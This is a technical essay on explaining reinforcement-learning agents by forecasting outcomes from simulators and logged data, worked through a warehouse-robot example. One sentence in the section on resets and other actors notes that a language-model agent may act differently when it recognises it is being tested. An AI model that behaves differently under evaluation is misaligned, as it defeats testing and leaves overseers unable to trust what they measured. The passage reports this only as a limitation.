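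Another way to summarise the future is to show extreme cases. In *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières, Cooper and Bannay (2023) show the user a probable run, a bad one and a good one. They prove that finding the exact best or worst run is so hard that no known method stays fast as runs get longer. They therefore treat the environment as a second agent, which learns to choose transitions that minimise the first agent's reward for the bad run or maximise it for the good one.

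The first test used Frozen Lake, a game in which the agent crosses slippery ice and moves in its intended direction only a third of the time. Each hostile or favourable run was scored against 10,000 random runs. On a small map, no random run from any of seven starting states was worse than the hostile run or better than the favourable one. By the rule of three, a random run would be worse than the hostile one less than about 0.03% of the time. On a larger map, the hostile run was at least as bad as 83% of random runs on average, and the weak results came mainly from states that the agent rarely visited. In a second game, with four drones in a windy area, the figure was 94%.

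A hostile environment can find a danger that 20 ordinary runs would probably miss, but it doesn't show how likely that danger is. The robot could be stranded on either route in the worst case, so the two would look equally dangerous. The method also needs a simulator that lets the analyst choose the transitions, not just reset the state. On one map where a careful agent could avoid every hole, the hostile environment learned nothing, and Saulières and colleagues consider this strong evidence of a good policy. It is strong evidence only if the search was thorough, because a hostile environment with too little training would also find nothing.

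Sreedharan and colleagues use the simulator to find missing conditions that make a user's plan fail and concepts that raise its cost. In a modified Montezuma's Revenge, an explanation might be that attacking with a skull on the left has a cost of at least 500. Their program takes random walks from states along the user's plan and the agent's, and 500 is the lowest cost it found for attacking when a skull was on the left. More sampling can only lower this figure, so a small sample may overstate the true minimum.

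They also calculate a probability that each explanation is correct, allowing for mistakes by the concept classifiers. The program found the right explanation in all their tests, but in one test the calculated probability was only 51% because the concept was so common. If an irrelevant concept is true in 95% of states, there is a 36% chance that 20 samples will fail to rule it out, by the same arithmetic as for missed strandings.

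### Explanations from learned world models

Some agents come with their own simulator, called a world model. This is a program, usually a neural network, that learns from data to predict the next state from the current state and action. DreamerV3, a well-known design, learns a world model during training and uses it to practise. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) adds a reverse model, which predicts the state that should have come before a given action and result. If the user wanted a different action, the reverse model generates a picture of the situation in which the agent would have taken it.

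One study trained agents to make coffee in a game world, then moved, blocked or removed objects. Participants who saw pictures from a reverse model identified the problem 65% of the time, compared with 27% for those who didn't. The reverse model is trained alongside the agent, so this explanation is built in. If an agent already has an ordinary world model, though, an analyst can use it for post hoc runs.

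The model learns from the states the agent visited. Singh and colleagues warn that its predictions may therefore be poor in unfamiliar situations, and that world models tend to forget transitions that don't matter to the agent's policy. This is a problem for explanations because the foil is often something the agent rarely does. The analyst can check how often the training data contain the foil action in similar states. The analyst can also train several models from different random starting points and see whether their predictions differ more for the foil than for the agent's own choice.

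A world model trained to predict the average next state also can't show what would have happened in one particular event. *Counterfactual World Models* uses the example of a boat pushed off course by a hidden current. The method estimates where a different heading would have taken the boat by starting from its observed position and adding the difference between the model's predictions for the two headings. Suppose the model predicts that heading east takes the boat 10 metres east and heading north takes it 10 metres north. The boat heads east and ends up 10 metres east and 3 metres south. The method estimates that heading north would have taken it 7 metres north.

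This works well over short periods if the action and the disturbance act as separate forces. In four simulated systems, it raised the share of variation that the predictions explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. It can fail when objects collide, or when the disturbance scales the action itself, as a worn motor does. It would not help much with the warehouse robot, because a blockage either stops the robot or doesn't.

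### How simulator errors grow

Suppose that, in every state, the simulator's probability for any set of next states is off by at most $\varepsilon$. After $h$ steps, the probability of an outcome can be off by up to $h\varepsilon$. An error of 0.01 per step can therefore grow to 0.30 over 30 steps. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replace this sum with a tighter limit, which in these terms is

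$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^h,$$

or 0.26 in the same example. One way to see this is to think of $\varepsilon$ as the chance, at each step, that the simulated run parts from the real one. A run that has already parted can't do so again, but the simple sum counts it as if it could.

For the robot, an error of 0.01 per step over eight steps could shift a probability by 7.7 percentage points, more than the entire stranding risk. Moving just one point of the short aisle's probability from quick delivery to stranding would change the decision, because the aisle's expected return would fall from 4.60 to 4.27, below the long route's 4.42. To keep the worst-case error below one point over eight steps, the per-step error $\varepsilon$ would have to be at most about 0.00125.

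Estimates of expected return can be further off because errors affect the reward at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, Lobel and Parr's formula allows an error of almost 50 out of a possible 100 for the same $\varepsilon$ of 0.01. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this kind of error growth as the reason some researchers limit runs in learned models to fewer than 10 steps.

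These are worst cases, and many errors don't affect the outcome in question. But Lobel and Parr prove that their limit is exact, so a better proof won't lower it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements must come from how simulators learn. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that learned models often do badly because their training doesn't minimise the kind of error the theory assumes. For example, a network might predict a slightly blurred image at each step. The error per pixel is small, but such an image never occurs in reality, so $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 in the theory's terms. The next prediction then starts from an image unlike anything in the training data.

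Errors like this often produce runs that begin plausibly and then drift, with warped shelves or a robot that passes through a wall. The analyst should compare the simulator with real data on both single-step transitions and outcome frequencies over the full horizon, because accuracy on single steps doesn't guarantee accurate frequencies. In a hand-built simulator, the fault is often a few wrong settings, such as floor grip or how long a blockage lasts. Runs with wrong settings can look normal, so the analyst should vary each setting over its plausible range and report whether the better route changes.

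### Resets, other actors and changed conditions

Resetting a simulator means restoring everything that affects the future. The analyst might put the robot back at the junction but forget its speed, its battery level or the forklift already on its way. Some agents also have a memory that must be restored, such as DreamerV3, which acts on a summary of what it has seen so far. One way to test the reset is to let some runs reach the junction naturally and continue, then reset the simulator to those same states and run it from there. If the outcome frequencies differ by more than chance would explain, the reset is not restoring everything that matters.

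Some simulators can only start from the beginning. If the simulator is repeatable, the analyst can replay the same actions with the same random numbers up to the junction, then use new random numbers. Otherwise, the analyst has to wait for the situation to arise. If it arises in one run out of 50, getting 59 useful runs takes about 2,950 runs in total.

At a real site, the operator may not know which state to reset the simulator to. In Gozlan and Goldman's test with the hidden blockage, the agent, the blockage and the tree of futures all ran in the same traffic simulator, so the simulated futures could presumably include the vehicle that the sensors missed. At a real junction, the operator would have to set up the simulator from sensor readings that show a clear lane. A sensible precaution is to start runs from several states that fit the readings, including one with a hidden blockage, and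 see how much the results vary.

Errors in simulating other actors matter mainly when the robot does something unusual. If the simulated forklifts just follow recorded paths, they won't brake when the robot takes a different route, and the foil will appear to cause collisions that a human driver would have avoided. The opposite mistake is to simulate drivers who always give way. The analyst can watch the simulated collisions to see whether anyone tried to avoid them, then repeat the comparison with more and less cautious drivers. If the better route depends on how the drivers behave, the explanation should include that. The agent can also behave differently in simulation than in the real world, as when a language-model agent recognises that it is being tested.

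An accurate simulator can become outdated if the warehouse moves its shelves, resurfaces the floor or starts handling heavier parcels. The simulated runs won't reveal these changes, so the operator can only notice them by continuing to count real outcomes. Suppose the simulated risk of stranding on the long route is 2%, but the robot gets stranded on 7 of its first 100 trips. If the real risk were still 2%, a result at least that bad would happen less than 1% of the time. The operator should therefore stop relying on the old explanation, update the simulator and run the comparison again.

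## Working from logged data: whose decisions were recorded and what they cover

Many owners of a trained agent have no simulator but have records of past decisions. Every transition in a log happened, so the analyst doesn't have to worry about wrong simulator settings. But a log contains only the situations that came up and the actions somebody chose in them.

How an analyst can use a log depends mainly on who made the recorded decisions. The logging policy is the rule behind those decisions, and the target policy is the rule to be explained. If the two are the same, the log is on-policy and the analyst can mostly rely on simple counts. If they differ, the log is off-policy, and simple counts can reflect the logging policy instead of the target policy.

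It isn't always obvious whose decisions a log records. The developer may have retrained the agent halfway through, left random exploration switched on or let staff override some decisions. The analyst can check by running the current policy on the recorded states and comparing its actions with the recorded ones. If the policy always takes the same action in a given state, any mismatch means that something other than the current policy made that decision.

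### Counting in the agent's own records

Suppose the warehouse robot has reached the junction 2,000 times under its current policy, entered the short aisle every time and got stranded 100 times. The estimated risk of getting stranded is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.1% to 6.0%. The calculation is the same as for simulated runs, and the analyst only has to assume that the warehouse hasn't changed since the data were logged.

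In larger problems the same state may never occur twice, so the analyst has to count what followed similar states. If only 20 recorded visits match the robot's current battery level and load, a single stranding moves the estimate by five percentage points. Pooling all 2,000 visits gives a steady estimate, but the risk when the battery is low could be much higher than that estimate. It helps to report how many visits matched and to check whether the estimate changes as the definition of "similar" widens.

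The dataset similarity explanation finds the recorded observation most similar to the current one and shows the user a video of what the agent did next. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, using Ms. Pac-Man agents trained for four different goals, such as eating dots or losing a life quickly. The 100 participants identified the right goal from the videos 53.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With the study's three other kinds of explanation, they were right 22.5% to 34.9% of the time.

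A video can convey what an agent is trying to do, but it doesn't show how likely an outcome is. There is a 90% chance that neither of two clips of the robot in the short aisle shows it getting stranded. Towers and colleagues take the clips from the agent's training, so a clip may show habits that the agent later dropped, unless the program uses only records made after training. If the program measures similarity by comparing the agent's internal activations, it will treat two scenes as alike whenever the agent does, even if one contains a forklift that the agent ignores.

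An agent's own records rarely contain the foil. If the robot always takes the short aisle, even a million visits would provide no data on the long route. The operator could let the robot choose its route at random on 5% of its visits, so that it takes the long route on 2.5% of them. It would then need almost 6,000 visits to collect 149 long-route runs, the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one stranding if the risk is 2% per run.

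The records are also less useful when the agent starts from a new state. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) describes an online study in which people watched recorded runs and then answered questions about how the policy would perform from different starting states. Some participants saw ten random runs, and others saw runs through the ten states where the policy's choice of action was most certain. The researchers expected both sets to be uninformative because none of the runs began from the starting states used in the test.

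### Success probabilities from training records

Cruz and colleagues use three methods to estimate a robot's chance of success, but not all of them give a correct answer for a finished agent.

The memory-based method, first published in 2019, divides the number of times a state-action pair occurs in successful episodes by the number of times it occurs in all episodes. In a test of the method, a simulated robot crosses a set of six rooms to reach a table, and each of the four middle rooms has an exit that ends the episode in failure.

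The counts start with the first training episode, when the robot is still exploring, so they mix results from every policy it has had. If the warehouse robot got stranded on 20% of its first 500 trips through the short aisle and 5% of the next 500, the method would give a risk of 12.5% for an agent whose risk is now 5%. If the analyst resets the counts after training and records new runs, the method is the same as ordinary counting. Cruz and colleagues warn that the method's memory use grows with the number of episodes, although their published algorithm clears its list after each episode and should need far less memory.

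The learning-based method updates its table of success probabilities after every transition:

$$\mathbb{P}(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbb{P}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\varphi + \mathbb{P}(s',a') - \mathbb{P}(s,a)\right].$$

Here $a'$ is the agent's next action, and $\varphi$ is 1 if the transition completes the task and 0 otherwise. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each entry moves. This update needs only recorded transitions, so an analyst can run it on a log from the trained agent.

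The learning rate should shrink as the number of visits grows. Cruz and colleagues keep it at 0.3 in the six-room task, which makes the entry for a final step about as noisy as an average over six visits. They plot averages over 20 trained robots, so their curves look much steadier than any single robot's table would.

The introspection-based method uses only the Q-values, with this formula:

$$\hat{P}_s = (1-\sigma)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}\frac{Q(s,a)}{R^T} + 1\right).$$

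$R^T$ is the reward for finishing the task and $\sigma$ describes how random the moves are. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. The formula's weakness is that it treats distance as risk. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action that is certain to succeed gets a success probability of only 77% if the reward is ten discounted steps away.

The formula assumes that the only reward comes at the goal, which isn't true of the warehouse robot. With $\sigma$ at zero, it gives an 83% chance of delivery for the short aisle and 82% for the long route. The true chances are 95% and 98%, so the formula ranks the routes in the wrong order even though the robot's Q-values are exact. *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios* (2022) extends the method to tasks that never end.

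### Reweighting another policy's records

Suppose an older controller produced the log of 2,000 junction visits. It chose its route at random, taking the short aisle 10% of the time. When something blocked the aisle, half the time it turned back and abandoned the delivery. The new agent always takes the short aisle and never turns back.

| What happened | Visits | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Took the long route | 1,800 | 0 |
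| Short aisle, no blockage, delivered | 160 | 10 |
| Short aisle, blocked, turned back | 20 | 0 |
| Short aisle, blocked, carried on, delivered | 15 | 20 |
| Short aisle, blocked, carried on, stranded | 5 | 20 |

A simple count gives 5 strandings in 200 short-aisle trips, or 2.5%. This is half the new agent's true risk, because the old controller often gave up before it could get stranded.

Importance weighting corrects for the difference by giving more weight to runs that the new agent would produce more often than the old controller did. The weight of a run is its probability under the target policy $\pi$ divided by its probability under the logging policy $\mu$. In the formula for the probability of a run that Bekkemoen gives, only the policy terms differ between the two, so the environment's terms cancel:

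$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The old controller's odds of choosing each action are therefore enough, and the analyst doesn't need to know how often blockages occur or how dangerous they are. If nobody recorded those odds, the analyst has to estimate them from the log, which adds some error.

A short-aisle run without a blockage gets a weight of $1/0.1 = 10$. If the old controller met a blockage and carried on, the weight is $1/(0.1 \times 0.5) = 20$. Runs that the new agent would never produce get zero. The estimated risk of stranding is then

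$$\frac{5 \times 20}{2{,}000} = 0.05,$$

which is correct. But it is much less certain than an estimate from 2,000 of the agent's own visits. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

$$\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{2{,}000^2}{24{,}000} \approx 167.$$

Roughly speaking, the log is worth about 167 of the agent's own runs.

Even that overstates the evidence for this question, because the estimate rests on only five strandings. One more or one fewer would move it by a percentage point, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 11.7%. The long route's risk, 2% (36 strandings in 1,800 trips), falls inside that interval, so the log isn't enough to establish that the short aisle is more dangerous.

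Longer horizons make the problem worse. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020) note in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* that the weights can grow exponentially with the horizon. If the old controller picks the new agent's action 80% of the time at each of 20 steps, only about 1.2% of its runs match at every step, and each of those gets a weight of about 87. The analyst can reduce the problem a little by weighting an event at step 5 only by the actions up to step 5, since later actions can't affect it.

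Capping the weights can also steady the estimate. In the example, a cap of 10 would reduce the estimated risk of stranding to 2.5%, the same wrong answer as the simple count. This happens because large weights belong to behaviour that the old controller rarely showed, and here that behaviour leads to stranding. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) studies better ways to limit the weights in systems that make one decision at a time, such as picking an advertisement. Any such limit still reduces variance but adds bias, so it helps to report the estimate with and without it.

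### Gaps in coverage

If the old controller never took the short aisle, the weight would be 1 divided by 0, and no statistical method could estimate from the log alone how trips through that aisle would go. The analyst would need a simulator, new trips or outside knowledge, such as another site's records.

Partial gaps are harder to notice. If the old controller sometimes took the short aisle but always turned back at a blockage, the log would contain plenty of short-aisle trips but no strandings, and the weighted estimate of the risk would be zero. An average weight well below 1 is a warning sign, since it should be close to 1. Here it would be 0.8, because the log is missing the 20% of the agent's futures that include a blockage.

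An analyst using a popular version of the method would miss this warning. That version divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of visits, which usually makes the estimate steadier. Here the estimate would be that the robot delivers every parcel by step 3. The analyst should therefore check the average weight before dividing by the sum.

Coverage gets worse as the number of possible actions grows. Aouali points out that when there are very many actions, some situations have little or no logged data for many of them. One method in his thesis assumes that related actions share hidden features, so data about one action also inform estimates for others. The log then doesn't have to include every action, but the estimate for a missing action depends on how closely it actually resembles the others.

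### Temporal Policy Decomposition

An analyst can also learn from one transition at a time, which avoids weighting whole runs. Ruggeri and colleagues do this in Temporal Policy Decomposition, their method for estimating expected future outcomes (the average outcome at each future step).

Let $G_h(s,a)$ be the expected total of an outcome over the first $h$ steps after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with $G_0 = 0$. For each transition with outcome $o$ and next state $s'$, the undiscounted form of the update is

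$$G_h(s,a) \leftarrow G_h(s,a) + \alpha\left[o + \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, G_{h-1}(s',a') - G_h(s,a)\right].$$

The analyst applies this for every $h$ from 1 up to the horizon. The one-step estimate comes directly from the data, and each later $h$-step estimate uses the $(h-1)$-step estimates at the next state. This differs from the learning-based method of Cruz and colleagues mainly in keeping a separate total for each horizon, which shows when an event is likely to happen as well as whether it will.

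The expected outcome at a single step is the difference between two neighbouring totals:

$$O_h^{\pi}(s,a) = G_{h+1}(s,a) - G_h(s,a).$$

For deliveries through the short aisle, the total is 0 after two steps, 0.80 after three through seven steps, and 0.95 after eight. Subtracting each total from the next gives the original timetable, with an 80% chance of delivery at step 3 and a 15% chance at step 8.

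The update doesn't need importance weights because it uses the action the target policy would choose in the next state, whatever the logging policy did there. It also works for actions that the target policy would never choose, as long as the data contain them, so the same procedure can explain the foil.

The method produced the explanations of the simulated taxi that fetches its passenger directly when it has 10 units of fuel but refuels first when it has 9. Pooling similar states can mislead in a case like this. An analyst who treated 9 and 10 units as similar would have averaged two quite different plans and described behavior that the taxi shows at neither fuel level.

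Ruggeri and colleagues report mean squared errors near $10^{-4}$, or a typical error of about 0.01, but the largest errors reach 0.78, for actions that the policy doesn't choose. One error of 0.78 among 6,000 otherwise perfect estimates would still give a mean squared error of about $10^{-4}$. For an event probability, an error that large could turn a 10% chance into 88%. Since the foil is usually an action the policy doesn't choose, a low average error gives little assurance that a comparison is accurate.

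The method is guaranteed to reach the right values only if every state-action pair keeps appearing in the data. Ruggeri and colleagues collected their data through exploratory interaction, so the taxi could keep trying actions its policy would avoid. Their test was therefore off-policy, but it didn't use a fixed archive, which has a set number of examples of each pair. An analyst can apply the update to an archive repeatedly, but this adds no new information, so the errors for rare actions could well be larger than in the taxi experiment.

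### Learned models and replayed conditions

A third method is to learn a model of the transitions from the log and simulate the target policy in it. With few enough states, the model can be learned by counting. The old controller met a blockage on 40 of its 200 short-aisle trips, and 5 of the 20 trips on which it carried on ended in a stranding. The estimated risk is $0.20 \times 0.25 = 0.05$.

Unlike importance weighting, this calculation uses the 20 trips on which the controller turned back, which help to show how often blockages occur. The gain is small here because most of the uncertainty comes from the 20 trips on which the controller carried on. It can be much larger in longer tasks, because the model can join the beginning of one recorded run to the end of another. With a table of states, repeating the update of Temporal Policy Decomposition over a fixed archive until the estimates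 stop changing gives the same answer as such a model.

A neural network trained as the model will also make predictions for actions it has never seen. These predictions look plausible, so the failure is harder to notice than with importance weighting, which fails visibly when an action is missing. Aouali warns of strong extrapolation bias when models estimate rewards for poorly covered actions, and transition models have the same weakness. The network's errors also grow with the horizon, as in any learned simulator.

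A log can cover actions nobody took if it records conditions the agent doesn't affect. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) explains controllers such as those that choose the picture quality of a streamed video as network speed changes. It replays recorded network conditions in a simulator while the unmodified controller makes the decisions. Because the simulator treats these conditions as independent of the controller's choices, the same recording can be used to simulate what would have followed a different choice.

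They train a separate network on these replays to predict the future return, split into picture quality, changes in quality and stalling. Some replays begin with an exploratory action so that the network also learns about actions the controller wouldn't normally take. In one example, the controller picked medium quality at one moment and high quality at another, although the recent history looked almost the same. A feature-importance method ranked the same inputs highest at both moments. According to the predicted returns, high quality would have caused stalling at the first moment but not at the second.

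The warehouse could do something similar if cameras recorded the forklifts in both aisles. The analyst could replay their movements with the robot on either route, even one that no robot had taken. This still requires a simulator for the robot itself, and it fails if forklift drivers react to the robot.

Records can also help show which of an agent's habits affect how well it meets its aims. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) study simulated robots that have to balance two aims, such as speed and saving energy. They record runs from the trained agent, with 5% random actions, and sort 20-step segments into groups of similar behaviour. They then train one imitation of the agent on all the segments, and others that each leave out one group. If an imitation trained without long leaps is slower but uses less energy, long leaps are probably how the agent gains speed. This method doesn't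 predict what will happen after a particular action, and its evidence comes from the imitations, not from the agent itself.

### Finding the records that matter most

Since a few records can determine an answer, it makes sense to find them and ask an expert to look at them. Gottesman and colleagues measure the influence of a transition by how much the estimated value of the policy would change without it:

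$$\tilde{I}_j = \frac{|\hat{v}_{-j} - \hat{v}|}{|\hat{v}|}.$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the estimate from all the data and $\hat{v}_{-j}$ is the estimate without transition $j$. They flag transitions with an influence above 5%. For importance weighting, they apply the same idea to whole runs. In the robot's log, removing one of the five strandings would lower the estimated risk from 5% to 4%, an influence of 20%, so the analyst should read all five incident reports.

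The check has three possible outcomes. If no transition has much influence, the estimate seems reliable, although Gottesman and colleagues stress that it could still be wrong for other reasons. If some transitions do, an expert should judge whether they are typical. If an influential transition leads to a state where the log has no action similar to the one the target policy would take next, the data can't support an estimate at all. A log from the controller that always turned back at a blockage would have this gap.

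They tested this on a cancer simulator by evaluating a plan to give chemotherapy for 15 months and then stop. With plenty of data, the check flagged nothing and the estimate was off by less than 1%. With too little data, the check found a dead end and the estimate was off by 38%. In a third case, the flagged transitions were typical responses to treatment and the error was 8%. In a fourth, they were extreme outliers that a doctor could recognise, and the error was 23%.

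They then used real intensive-care records to evaluate a policy for treating dangerously low blood pressure. The policy copied the most common treatment among the 50 most similar recorded states, so the records should have covered it unusually well. Even so, 6 of the 6,863 transitions were influential enough to flag.

In one record, which had an influence of 29%, a patient's blood pressure appeared to plunge, yet nobody gave treatment. An intensive-care doctor noticed that the patient was alert and otherwise stable, and concluded that the reading was either an error or a brief, harmless dip. In another record, treatment seemed to come one step too late, which the doctor attributed to a wrong timestamp. After the researchers corrected the two records, they no longer had a large influence.

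### Causes missing from the records

Checking individual records won't reveal a cause that is missing from all of them. Doctors tend to give the strongest treatment to the patients who worry them most. If the record doesn't include what worried them, the treatment can look harmful because sicker patients received it. Gottesman and colleagues note that medical data often have many such unobserved confounders, which are unrecorded causes of both the decision and the outcome. They also report that leading methods for evaluating a policy from another policy's data often can't tell obviously good policies from obviously bad ones in settings such as healthcare.

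The same thing can happen in the warehouse. Suppose a dispatcher sent the robot down the short aisle after checking that it looked clear, instead of the old controller choosing the aisle at random. Only 2% of the recorded short-aisle trips might then meet a blockage, instead of 20%. Even with the right weights for turning back, the analyst would estimate the risk of stranding at about 0.5%, a tenth of the new agent's true risk, and a larger log would increase the analyst's confidence in that estimate without correcting it.

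The log may not reveal the dispatcher, so the analyst has to ask how people made the decisions and what they could see. Logs from software are safer in this respect. If a controller's choice depends only on its recorded inputs and its own random numbers, no hidden cause can have influenced it. An operator who expects to need explanations later can record every input, the probability of each action and every human override.

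## What the agent will do and what the agent expected

Simulated runs and logged data can show what the warehouse robot is likely to do, but not what its training led it to expect, which may be different. Suppose the robot trained in a warehouse where the short aisle was blocked on 5% of trips, and it now works in one where the aisle is blocked on 20%. At both sites, one blockage in four strands the robot. The forecast for the new site is therefore a 5% risk of stranding in the short aisle, but the robot learned to prefer that aisle when the risk was only 1.25%.

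An operator deciding whether to let the robot into the aisle needs the forecast. A developer working out why the robot prefers the aisle, and what to fix, also needs to know what the robot expected. Here, an agent's expectation is the mix of future states that training built into its Q-values. This doesn't imply that the agent has beliefs as a person does.

### Why Q-values hide the expected path

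Yau, Russell and Hadfield argue in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that nobody can recover this expectation from a trained agent's Q-values. Their proof uses a small chain of decisions without chance or discounting, in which the agent goes up or down twice and earns a reward only at the end.

| First move | Reward if the second move is up | Reward if the second move is down |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 | 1 |
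| Down | 1 | 2 |

The best total is 2 whichever way the agent starts, so an analyst who sees that the starting state has a value of 2 can't tell which path the agent expected to follow. The theorem extends this to any environment with more than one optimal policy.

In such a short chain, the ambiguity affects only the first move. If the analyst asks what follows from going up, the Q-values at the next state show that the agent would go up again. The problem is more serious when the tie comes later. If an earlier action leads to the start of this chain, that action also has a Q-value of 2, whichever path the agent takes next.

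Even without ties, a Q-value can't distinguish between futures that have the same expected return. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) prove more broadly that even a model that gives the correct value of every state under every policy can be wrong about how the environment behaves. For example, it can be wrong about anything that never affects reward, such as whether the lights are on in the aisle.

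### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem limits what an analyst can infer from the values, but it doesn't rule out forecasting what the agent will do. An analyst who can query the policy at the start of the chain can immediately see whether the agent goes up or down. If the agent breaks ties at random, the analyst can estimate the odds from repeated runs. Yau and colleagues conclude that post hoc explanations of an agent's intended outcomes are impossible, but that doesn't affect simulation methods such as van der Waa and colleagues', which predict what the agent will do rather than explain what it intended.

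Value estimates can also reveal part of what an agent has learned. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) edited states of Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and recorded how a trained agent's value estimates changed. The agent needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond, so they compared states with both, only the diamond, only the pickaxe, or neither. The estimate was highest for the state with both in 95.6% of test cases, compared with the 25% expected from random ranking. The network had therefore learned more than a link between diamonds and reward. But this test doesn't show whether the agent expected to reach the diamond, or by what route.

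The same value estimates helped explain why the agent ended 69% of its games by walking into lava, which carried no penalty. In 72% of the states just before it did so, the estimate was negative, meaning the network predicted that penalties would outweigh rewards. When Naderi and colleagues trained an agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it did not behave this way.

The theorem also doesn't cover the rest of the network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a Sokoban agent that has no explicit world model. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict the agent's future moves from its internal activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would step there again and from which direction. Another did the same for pushing boxes.

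To test whether the agent used this information, they changed its activations by adding the probes' patterns for a longer route. In levels with a short and a long path, adding these patterns at the last layer made the agent take the long path 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random patterns. For box pushes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. An analyst with access to the network can therefore sometimes read a planned path from a trained agent. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces how a network of the same design builds these plans. Much of this evidence comes from one type of network playing one game, so it may not carry over to the warehouse robot.

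A more general result covers agents that can pursue many goals. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an analyst can extract a predictive model of the environment from the policy of any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this to agents that act partly at random, although the extracted model is less accurate. The warehouse robot has only one goal, so neither proof applies to it.

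### Recording the expectation during training

Yau and colleagues' remedy is to record the expected states while the agent learns. Their belief map, $\mathbf{H}(s,a)$, lists how often the agent expects to visit every state-action pair after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. Whenever the agent updates a Q-value, it also updates the map:

$$\mathbf{H}(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbf{H}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\,\mathbf{H}(s',a^*) - \mathbf{H}(s,a)\right].$$

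Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a table with a 1 for the current state-action pair and 0 everywhere else, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state $s'$. The update is the same as Q-learning's, except that it adds a visit in place of a reward.

The map is consistent with the Q-values if multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding the results gives the Q-value. Yau and colleagues prove by induction that this holds throughout training for tables that start at zero:

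1. At the start, every expected visit and every Q-value is zero, so the two sides match.
2. Suppose they match before an update. Both updates use the same transition, learning rate and next action, so multiplying the map's update by the rewards gives exactly the Q-value's update. The two sides still match afterwards.

The proof assumes that each state-action pair always carries the same reward. If the robot trained with the aisle blocked 5% of the time, its map for the short aisle would contain 3.225 steps, 0.9875 deliveries and 0.0125 strandings. Its Q-value would be

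$$10 \times 0.9875 - 20 \times 0.0125 - 3.225 = 6.40.$$

The guarantee doesn't hold for deep networks. They start from random weights, so the two sides don't match at the beginning. The second step of the proof also fails, because adjusting a network's weights changes its output for many states at once, and the map's network makes different errors from the Q-value network. In a taxi game, the deep agent's comparisons between two actions looked similar to the table-based agent's but were noticeably fuzzier. Belief maps also grow quickly. A taxi game with 500 states and 6 actions has 3,000 Q-values, but a full map has 9 million entries.

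Yau and colleagues' clearest example is a simplified game of blackjack. They trained one agent well and trained another on a small, fixed replay buffer (a store of past transitions). When the player held 7 and the dealer showed 5, the second agent's map overstated the chance of going bust after taking a card. This agent also stopped drawing too early. No single card can take a hand of 7 past 21, so the map must have included busts on later draws. Forward simulation would reveal the early stopping but not the overstated risk, since an agent that stops early rarely goes bust. This is only one example, and they don't report how large the error was.

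The map and a simulation can differ even when nothing went wrong in training. In a game about balancing a pole on a cart, repeated simulations from the same state all gave the same run, while the map showed many possible futures. Yau and colleagues attribute this to the agent sorting every position and speed into just 162 categories, so that it couldn't tell many different states apart.

Applying the update to new runs of the finished agent would produce a forecast, not the original map. But if the agent used tables and someone kept every training transition in order, an analyst could start from zero and rebuild both the Q-values and the map. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the training log contains information that the final Q-values lack.

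### Comparing a Q-value with a simulation

Without a belief map, the analyst can still compare the agent's Q-value with its average return in simulation. The robot's Q-value for the short aisle is 6.40, and its average simulated return is 4.60. The analyst first needs to check whether chance could explain this gap of 1.80. It easily could with 20 runs, because the simulated average then has a standard error of about 1.6. With 1,000 runs, the standard error falls to about 0.23, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

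The gap then shows a mismatch but not its cause. Blockages may have been rarer in training. The developer may have used a delivery reward of 11.9 instead of 10, which would also give a Q-value of 6.40. The simulator could be wrong, and the real aisle may be blocked only 5% of the time. Or the learning algorithm may have inflated the value.

Inflated values are common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) compared the value estimates of agents trained on six Atari games with the returns those agents collected. The estimates were consistently too high, sometimes vastly. Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the next state, which is likely to be an overestimate. If ten actions are all worth 0 and their estimates are off by random amounts between −1 and 1, the highest estimate will average 0.82.

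van Hasselt and colleagues show that estimation errors of any kind can cause this bias. They reduce it by using one set of estimates to choose the next action and another to value it. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) defines overestimation as a Q-value above the true value of the policy that always picks the highest-valued action. Calling the robot's gap an overestimate would therefore only give it a name.

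The long route's Q-value can help narrow down the cause. It should still be 4.42, in line with the simulation, if only the blockages changed, but would be about 6.28 if the delivery reward had been 11.9.

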